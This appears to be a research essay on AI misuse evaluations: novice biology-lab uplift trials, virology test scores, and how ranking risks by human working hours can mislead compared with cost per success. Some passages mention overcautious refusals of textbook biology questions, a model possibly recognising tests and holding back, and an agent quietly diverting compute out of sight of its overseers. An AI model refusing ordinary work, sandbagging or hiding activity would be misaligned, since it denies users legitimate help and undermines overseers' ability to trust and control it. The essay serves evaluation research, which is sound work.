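The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, contains 322 questions about practical laboratory work, focusing on why experiments go wrong. An answer counts only if it includes every correct option, which partly explains the low expert baseline of 21.6%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026).

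SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model a score of about 61%, three points above GPT-6 Astra. Progress was uneven, because GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on separate tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio tested it with the biological filters off and left out any questions it refused, so ordinary users would get less help than the score suggests. The model also gets about four in ten questions wrong, and a novice may not be able to tell which answers are wrong.

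Written answers also cost little to produce. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small comparison in which an expert molecular biologist graded several models' research reports on a technique for preparing clinical samples. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 85% in under four minutes for five cents, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75% for $2.15. If an expert needed two hours at $150 an hour to write an equally good report, DeepSeek's efficiency ratio would be 6,000. One question and one grader are too few to rank the models, but the price gap would remain even if the grades were badly wrong.

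Novices benefit from this knowledge in written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of such tasks. The AI users were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they often did worse than the models alone, so some of the models' ability was lost even without laboratory work. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and another 47 did the programming tasks.

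### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of novices doing physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless stand-in for the virus. Nobody gave them a protocol or showed them how to use the equipment.

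Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the end of the study.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

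| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | Not significant (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | Significant (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row represents four people with AI and five without. Its interval is so wide that AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after seeing the results. The model combines all five tasks and estimates an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little on a typical task.

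AI did help people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The internet group did better only at finishing the DNA assembly.

The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Earlier hands-on studies were even smaller. One split ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory into a group using OpenAI's o1 and the internet and a group using only the internet, and it also found no significant difference.

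So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a modest one. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who are better able than novices to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question.

### Why good answers did not lead to finished experiments

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the work done. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard because sterile technique and judging cells by eye require tacit knowledge.

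Wrong advice was a second obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the DNA assembly task using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which is computer work rather than manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt.

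Twelve people in the AI group completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the manual part was less of a barrier than it first appeared. If all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a sound plan and succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because those who found a workable plan may also have been better at the manual work. Even at that rate, 35 of the 60 would have failed, so better advice would remove only part of the obstacle.

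The model also could not detect some failures, because it had only what users typed or uploaded, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Test questions written by experts already include the relevant details, but a novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not know what to mention. Still, people who uploaded more images or used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have solved the problem.

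Models have trouble with real laboratory records even when no novice is involved. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and had them choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. Each agent tried each task only once. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, a company that seeks partners for this kind of work.

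Like *LabBench*, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a new test built on messier evidence. Its 100 tasks use raw results because earlier tests relied on images that scientists had selected for publication and could miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

Slow feedback makes every other problem in laboratory work worse. An experiment may fail days after the mistake that ruined it, and trying again takes time. If one attempt at a step takes a week and works one time in ten, eight attempts take eight weeks and give a 57% chance of at least one success. An agent with the same odds on a ten-minute hacking task could make eight attempts in 80 minutes.

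Materials were also an obstacle, even though participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose supplies from a list. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues did not require participants to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attempt would be harder in these respects, though a determined group could take longer than eight weeks or recruit somebody with experience.

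### How strong a barrier is inexperience?

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, that following a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing a failure no manual describes takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but think the simplest misuse requires only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

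The trial supports part of this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells in eight weeks, but only 6.6% completed all three core tasks. Many novices can evidently learn basic skills, but combining them is much harder. The main disagreement is over how much expert judgment a dangerous outcome would require, which a trial with a harmless stand-in cannot settle.

### What would remove the bottleneck

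Even free AI would hardly change the total cost, because laboratory work is a bottleneck step. The heaviest user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens, which would cost at most $70 even at Claude Fable 5.1's price for written text. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours of work, or about $5,400 at the average US wage.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written prompts much better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift, which is reasonable because GPT-5.5 came out about eight months after the trial ended and GPT-6.2 Astra seven months after that. But better advice does not guarantee that people will complete an experiment, and only a new trial with people could measure how much of the improvement carries over to laboratory work.

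Automation could take over the manual work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a university laboratory where agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The laboratory worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner concludes that such laboratories could lower barriers to risky work, but that this one does not show that novices could do anything dangerous.

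OpenAI has begun to measure the same ability in simulation. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, and a simulation contains only the failures its designers thought to include.

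Someone can also avoid the manual work by paying a remote service to run an experiment. The service can still prevent misuse by checking who the customer is and what the experiment is for. A novice's lack of manual skill protects the public only by accident, and that protection fades as the novice practices. A service's checks can be stricter, but they work only if every service applies them.

Trained scientists already have the manual skills, so good answers from an AI could help them more than they help novices. There are far fewer trained scientists than novices, and most do not want to cause harm.

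### The case for precaution

A bottleneck protects people from fraud by limiting the number of crimes, but it offers less protection when a single success could be catastrophic. As an invented example, suppose a fraud costs victims $1 billion a year, while an engineered outbreak would do $10 trillion of damage and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. The outbreak's expected cost is $10 billion a year. If AI raised the chance of an outbreak by 10%, to 1.1 in 1,000, the expected cost would rise by $1 billion a year, as much as the fraud costs in total. No trial with 153 people could detect an effect that small.

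The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial makes a fivefold effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, since the upper limit for a typical task was 2.62. The forecasters' past predictions are also a reason for caution, because they and the experts had predicted that AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 12% to 27%.

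Developers cannot easily wait for a trial to find uplift before adding safeguards. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, by which time newer models were available. A developer that waited would leave each model open to the public without safeguards for months before anyone knew whether it provided uplift. Filters can be added to a closed model later, but they would not reverse an outbreak that had already happened.

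OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, one level below "Critical", and says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts that the model belongs at "Critical" but is not confident, partly because it may recognise tests and hold back. Turner's post on the system card reports that two experts in pandemic science who examined the model for OpenAI found it weak at devising new kinds of biological threat. A "High" rating therefore does not mean that the model is dangerous at every step.

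### The case against strict safeguards

Critics can point to the same trial, which found no significant uplift in the main outcome even with the safety filters off. Scores on written tests had led people to expect a large uplift. If those scores overstate what novices can do, safeguards based on them will restrict useful work without preventing much harm.

Refusals hinder researchers. A post on bede.im, by a researcher who works with microbial DNA sequences, describes Claude models refusing test questions about the structure of DNA and basic terms in sequence analysis. In the comparison of reports on clinical samples, Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the refusal cost half as much as DeepSeek's complete answer. A filter on one company's model does little to stop someone who can get the same answer elsewhere for five cents.

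This objection is strong against refusing textbook questions, which has almost no benefit because the information is freely available, but weaker against restricting detailed help with the most dangerous work. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the models it used are out of date. Open models limit what any safeguard can achieve, but usually only after a delay that laboratories and health agencies can use to prepare.

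Some protections would be useful whether or not AI can turn a novice into a capable attacker. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers should pay more attention to accidents, which are more frequent than misuse but usually less severe. AI is likely to bring more people into biological work, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Better safety systems would reduce accidents among them and make it harder for anyone to get unauthorised access to dangerous materials.

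## Whether human-time measures rank risks in the wrong order

A targeted phishing email takes a person about half an hour, while the laboratory work behind a biological weapon takes weeks. An evaluator who ranked dangers by human working time would put the weapon first, and almost everyone would agree. The evaluator would also rank a day-long network intrusion above the email, but that ranking is less certain because an offender may be able to send thousands of emails with the resources needed for one intrusion.

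The argument that human time ranks risks in the wrong order has three premises:

1. The human-time anchor puts tasks in order of the hours a skilled person needs.
2. Expected harm depends on the cost per success, on how many successes an offender achieves and on the damage each one does.
3. Efficiency ratios differ widely between tasks, so hours are a poor guide to what a success costs with AI.

If all three are true, ranking risks by human hours can give a different order than ranking them by expected harm.

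### A worked example

Suppose a person's time costs $60 an hour and an offender has $10,000 to spend on one of two harmful tasks. The tasks and their efficiency ratios are invented.

| | 12-minute task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Person's cost per success | $12 | $480 |
| Efficiency ratio | 500 | 3 |
| AI's cost per success | 2.4 cents | $160 |
| Successes for $10,000 with a person | 833 | 21 |
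| Successes for $10,000 with AI | About 417,000 | About 62 |

A budget B pays for B × r/(w × t) successes, where r is the efficiency ratio, w is the hourly wage and t is the time the task takes a person. Here the offender can afford about 6,700 times as many successes at the short task. A success at the long task must therefore do about 6,700 times as much harm for the two tasks to rank equally.

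Only part of that gap comes from AI. The long task takes a person 40 times as long as the short one, so someone with $10,000 could already complete the short one 40 times as often. The difference in efficiency ratios multiplies this by 167, to about 6,700. AI therefore reverses the order only if a success at the long task does between 40 and 6,700 times as much harm as a success at the short one.

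Suppose each short task costs a victim $50 and each long one $50,000. Spending $10,000 on human labour then causes about $42,000 of damage through short tasks or $1.04 million through long ones. Spending the same amount on AI causes $20.8 million through short tasks or $3.1 million through long ones, so the short task becomes the greater danger.

A small amount of human work greatly narrows the gap. If someone has to spend one minute on each short task, the cost per success rises from 2.4 cents to $1.02 and the gap falls from a factor of 6,700 to about 160. If a bottleneck step limits the offender to 100 successes, as a shortage of money mules limited the password thieves Herley describes, the gap is only 1.6.

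### Which risks developers rate in hours

A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated AI research tasks by human time, with thresholds that included 8 and 40 hours. Each threshold is a score that an expert would need about that long to reach. Mythos Preview passed two of the three 40-hour thresholds. METR (2026) says its expenditure horizon generalises such thresholds to any budget.

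Anthropic has since stopped relying on these tasks. It did not run them for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that recent models had beaten the best human results on many of the tasks. Anthropic's current thresholds for the most serious risks do not mention hours.

| Risk | What the threshold requires | Main evidence |
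|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Replacing all research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically faster progress because of AI | Staff's own use of the model, trends in capability and research speed |
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Expert testing, written and computer-based tests |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Replacing scarce, world-leading specialists | Expert testing, biological design tests |
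| Cyberattacks, upper tier | Complete autonomous operations with new techniques | Tests of how far a model gets in exploiting software flaws |

The threshold for automated research includes a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of five". Presumably, a model that cost five times as much as the staff would still count. Its efficiency ratio would be 0.2, so a model could meet the threshold and still be too expensive to be worth using. Anthropic also has a test called CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of problems that the company's engineers once solved. Anthropic expects a full substitute for its researchers to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

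Biology evaluations still use human time to estimate how much work a model saves. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the later card for Mythos 5.2 on a 16-hour planning exercise. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the increase of almost 80% in estimated human time did not mean that a finished result was close.

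AISI relies more heavily on human time, because it reports time horizons for hacking. But neither AISI nor Anthropic measures fraud, hacking and biology on a single scale of hours. The first premise therefore holds for some tests within a domain, but not for how Anthropic compares domains. Readers are more likely to make the mistake, by treating a headline time horizon as a general measure of danger.

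METR itself now uses other evidence to assess new models. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview, and added three tests of its own. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, partly because of its performance on a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

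Replacing hours with a measure of research speed has not settled the question. Anthropic's September card reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's wider investigation as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra also notes that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic withholds many of its measures of acceleration, whereas another evaluator can rerun a task with a 40-hour threshold.

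### What a cheap success adds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) support the second premise, that harm depends on cost and numbers as well as difficulty. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they point out that attackers may invest in a model that performs below human level if automation makes new kinds of attack possible. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

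A fixed budget is a simplification because offenders can reuse the money they take. If the offender in the example keeps the victim's $50 each time, the first 200 successes return the $10,000. The offender can then continue for as long as there are victims and a way to collect the money. The number of successful profitable crimes therefore depends more on the bottleneck steps than on the starting budget. An attacker who wants only to cause damage gets nothing back, so the budget still limits the number of attacks.

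An evaluator should also subtract the harm that offenders could do without AI. In the example, AI adds about 416,000 successes at the short task and 42 at the long one. For the two tasks to rank equally by added harm, each success at the long task would have to do about 10,000 times as much damage as one at the short task, instead of 6,700 times.

### Efficiency within and between domains

Real efficiency ratios vary at least as much as the invented ones. The ratio is below 1 for romance-scam messages when the alternative is trafficked labour, 31 or 390 for phishing emails, and perhaps 6,000 for a written report on a laboratory technique. These estimates depend on assumed wages, and the last comes from a single question. But the spread would still be wide even if the estimates had large errors, so the third premise is sound.

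The ratios do not simply fall as tasks get longer. The program Opus 4.7 rebuilt would take an engineer weeks, yet its ratio of between 40 and 325 is similar to the range for a half-hour phishing email. AISI's token-budget study supports the same conclusion for hacking and software tasks.

A defender of human-time measures can therefore reply that, within a domain, human hours predict the compute a task needs and so its cost. Suppose both tasks in the example were hacking tasks and the 12-minute one had a ratio of 500. AISI's results would then imply a ratio of about 500 to 1,500 for the 8-hour task. On the same budget, the offender could succeed at the short task 13 to 40 times as often as at the long one, which is far below 6,700. This is a good reply, and it means the serious errors come mostly from comparing different kinds of work.

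AISI counted tokens, but token prices differ between models. Ruiloba Portilla reports that larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones. An offender might therefore use a small, cheap model for the short task. If its tokens cost a tenth as much and it used no more of them, the gap would be 130 to 400 even within hacking.

### A measure built to forecast autonomy

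METR developed the time horizon to track how much work agents can do on their own. METR doesn't claim that the metric measures harm, so it would be unfair to blame METR because the metric ranks fraud too low.

A horizon needs careful interpretation even as a measure of autonomy. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that people can hand over. An agent may need help five times instead of ten but fail in more complicated ways, and if each problem takes twice as long to fix, the person saves no time. METR says that to estimate how much an agent speeds up research, evaluators have to measure the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

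The time a task takes a human is a better guide to the risk of loss of control than to the risk of misuse. An AI without a human accomplice may have to complete long sequences of work alone, so its time horizon on such work is relevant evidence. But a fraudster can use the same AI for one five-minute step and do the rest himself.

Uneven abilities still complicate forecasts of autonomy. Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers use safety frameworks to look for "precursor" abilities, easier ones that should appear before the dangerous ones and give warning. Human time is a natural way to decide which abilities are easier. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that a precursor may arrive at the same time as the dangerous ability, or never arrive. GPT-5's uneven results also showed that passing or failing a two-hour test is weak evidence of whether a model can do a particular dangerous task that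 takes a person two hours.

### When one success is enough

Another objection is that severity should matter most when the concern is catastrophe. An outbreak that does $10 trillion of damage is as bad as 200 billion thefts of $50 each, which is far more thefts than there are people to steal from. Repeating such small thefts could not do as much damage, however high the AI's efficiency ratio.

Evaluators have to weigh severity against probability. In the example, spending $10,000 on the short task caused $20.8 million of damage. Spending the same amount on a biological attack would do as much expected harm if it raised the chance of the $10 trillion outbreak by about two in a million. An evaluator who thinks the increase would be larger should rank the biological risk first, even if almost every attempt would fail.

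This objection is right about catastrophes, but it supports ranking risks by severity rather than by hours. Human time puts the outbreak above the theft only because laboratory work is slow. Rebuilding a bioinformatics program also takes a person weeks, and nobody would rank that among the worst dangers. Anthropic's biological thresholds avoid the problem by including severity in their definition, which covers weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm.

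Anthropic limits its main safety policy to the most serious risks, so ordinary fraud falls outside it however cheap it becomes. That is reasonable for a policy about catastrophes. The company also tests how often its models refuse harmful requests, but refusal rates don't measure what a successful fraud costs. Someone else, such as a government or a bank, may have to measure that cost.

### Four errors and their remedies

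Human-time measures can lead evaluators into four different errors, and no single replacement would catch them all.

| Error | Remedy | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating short, repeatable harms low | Cost per success | Trials with people wherever software cannot judge success | Real victims may behave differently, and prices change quickly |
| Cutting off long tasks with a small budget | Score curves over a range of budgets | From a few thousand dollars to hundreds of thousands | A flat curve is not proof of a limit |
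| Comparing horizons between domains | Separate human baselines | Thousands of hours of timed work | The domains still have no common scale of harm |
| Mistaking a skill for a finished harm | Uplift trials and bottleneck checks | Months of work with many participants | Safe tasks may predict dangerous ones poorly |

#### Short tasks and cost per success

Cost per success is easy to measure when a computer can tell whether an attempt worked, as in most hacking tests. In fraud, a success means a real person loses money, so researchers can't ethically run a real trial. Even a harmless substitute for one would need many people. If 1% of recipients of a fake email would pay, a trial the size of the 101-person phishing study would produce about one payment on average, too few to estimate the rate.

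Simulated victims are cheaper but may not respond as people do. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals could run influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range for the company's upper tier of harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the targets were simulated. Influence campaigns consist largely of short, repeated messages, so the measurement is weak for the kind of activity where low costs matter most.

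Any figure for cost per success also goes out of date quickly. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the AI cost halves in a little over three months. Results stay useful for longer if evaluators report the human and AI costs separately, since only the AI cost should fall at that rate.

#### Long tasks and score curves

Evaluators cap spending to keep their tests affordable and comparable. AISI points out that this assumes a larger budget would hardly change the result, which used to be roughly true. A low cap makes long tasks look harder for AI than they are, so an evaluator may rank their risks too low, the opposite of the error with short tasks.

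In one of Anthropic's biological tests, a token cap made the comparison between models and people uneven. Human participants had two to three hours to analyse measurements of RNA sequences and design better ones, which would cost $300 to $450 at $150 an hour. The models had one million tokens, which would cost at most $50 at Fable 5.1's price, plus the rental of a chip. Mythos 5.1 still matched the top human performers. This is good evidence that the model is cheaper than an expert at this task, but it doesn't show how much better the model would do with an expert's budget.

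Anthropic also ran the test with two million tokens, 24 hours and eight earlier attempts to learn from. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, including one on which earlier models had not improved. That suggests a larger budget might have helped, though access to the earlier attempts could explain the whole gain.

Drawing a full curve need not be expensive for hacking tasks, but it can be for open-ended research. AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each with a cap of 50 million tokens, so eight attempts at each of its 78 tasks would cost about $6,200. METR allowed up to $10,000 for each NanoGPT run, and at that limit eight runs on each of ten problems would cost up to $800,000.

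Better tools may help a model where more tokens do not, so a curve that levels off does not prove that the model has reached its limit. Barnett and Thiergart cite an older hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

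Agents may also stop before they have used their full budget. In one version of a software exploitation test, Anthropic automatically told the model to keep trying if it stopped early without full success. Evaluators who raise the budget should check how much of it the agent uses, or they may mistake an early stop for a lack of ability.

#### Separate baselines for each domain

To rank tasks by difficulty in a new domain, an evaluator has to time people doing them. METR's original study used 2,529 hours of human work, which would cost about $380,000 at $150 an hour. Repeating the study for fraud, laboratory work and physical sabotage would cost over a million dollars, and some of the tasks would be unsafe or illegal to test.

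The evaluator must then check whether human time predicts success in that domain. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. If a domain fails this check, evaluators should report scores or costs without converting them to hours.

METR (2026) found that its time-horizon estimates became more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of its tasks. Correcting one mistake in how it fitted the curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. In a domain with fewer tasks than METR's, estimates would presumably become this sensitive sooner.

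Separate baselines for each domain prevent false comparisons between them, but they do not show which domain is more dangerous. If a model has a 12-hour horizon in hacking and a one-hour horizon in some laboratory task, an evaluator still needs the cost, number and severity of successes to compare the risks.

#### Uplift trials and bottleneck checks

The best way to find out whether an AI's skill helps people cause harm is to give some people the AI and compare them with people who don't have it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributes anything. RAND's cyber studies show why this condition is useful, since an agent completed challenges on which novices with chatbots had made little progress.

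Vaccaro and colleagues propose the uplift ratio U = H_AI/H as the main result, where H_AI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance without it. They recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and suggest a fivefold uplift as an example. For success rates of p without AI and q with it, each group needs roughly

n = 13 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(q − p)²

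In the largest laboratory trial, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core tasks. The formula gives these numbers for a similar trial:

| Effect of AI on the success rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Five times as high | 53 |
| Twice as high | About 530 |
| 10% higher | About 38,000 |

The actual trial had 76 or 77 people in each group, enough to detect a fivefold effect, but no realistic trial could detect a 10% increase.

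The uplift ratio is also unstable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the AI has given people a new capability and deserves the highest scrutiny. An infinite ratio is a sensible reason to look more closely, but a single lucky participant could produce it.

Researchers must use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones, and the two may not match. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that a safe task predicts performance on similar tasks, explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data. A task that passes could still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the dangerous task may be less similar to the safe task than those used for the check.

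Trials also take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running trials only as spot checks. These estimates would have to be based on trials of older models, and they could be wrong. In biology, high scores on written tests led forecasters to expect an uplift that did not appear in the laboratory trial.

A bottleneck check is faster. Experts list the steps needed to cause a harm and judge which the model makes easier and which still need a person, materials or money. Anthropic did something similar when it asked its scientifically trained fellows to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1. The model contributed a lot to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols and practical arrangements.

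Such judgments can vary greatly between experts. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. Because trials are expensive, evaluators could use bottleneck checks to choose the steps that most need one. A disagreement as large as the one in chemistry would be a good reason to run a trial.

### What budget should a safety evaluation assume?

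Three of the remedies depend on how much inference compute the evaluator gives the AI. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single scores hide safety-relevant trends because models do better with more inference compute. He wants evaluators to plot performance against compute, and developers to update their safety frameworks for "realistic high-compute use", though deciding what counts as realistic is hard.

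Criminals seeking a profit have reason to spend only up to what they expect to earn. Under the assumptions in the phishing trial, each email brought in about $1.72, so evaluators would learn little about ordinary phishing from a test that let a model spend $50 on one email. A ransomware group can justify spending thousands of dollars on one company, and a state may spend millions to break into a particular network. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state's resources and expertise.

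Another option is to set the AI's budget for each task at what it would cost to hire a person, which is $12 for the 12-minute task and $480 for the 8-hour one. This directly tests whether AI is cheaper than a person. But that limit is too low for catastrophic harms, because an attacker who cannot hire the expert they need may be willing to pay ten times the expert's wage for a model that can do the work.

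Falling prices are a reason to test models with larger budgets than offenders have today. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a $1,300 test now shows roughly what $100 will buy a year from now. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw them. The developer of a closed model can test it again as prices fall.

Loss of control needs a different standard, since no outside offender is paying. A reasonable starting point is the amount an agent could spend without attracting attention. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use is $2,400 a day, or about $50,000 over a month of working days. A test capped at $50 would match ten minutes of that use, assuming an eight-hour day. An agent hiding its activity could divert only part of the researcher's budget, but even 1% would be $500 a month.

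No single budget suits all these cases, so evaluators should publish the whole curve of score against budget, as Brown recommends, and mark the budgets of different attackers on it. An attacker who can retry freely will favour the budget with the lowest cost per success, while one with a single target may spend far more on one attempt. For catastrophic harms, the curve should extend to the budget of the richest plausible attacker. If testing at that budget is unaffordable, the evaluator should report the highest measured score as a minimum and state whether scores were still rising.
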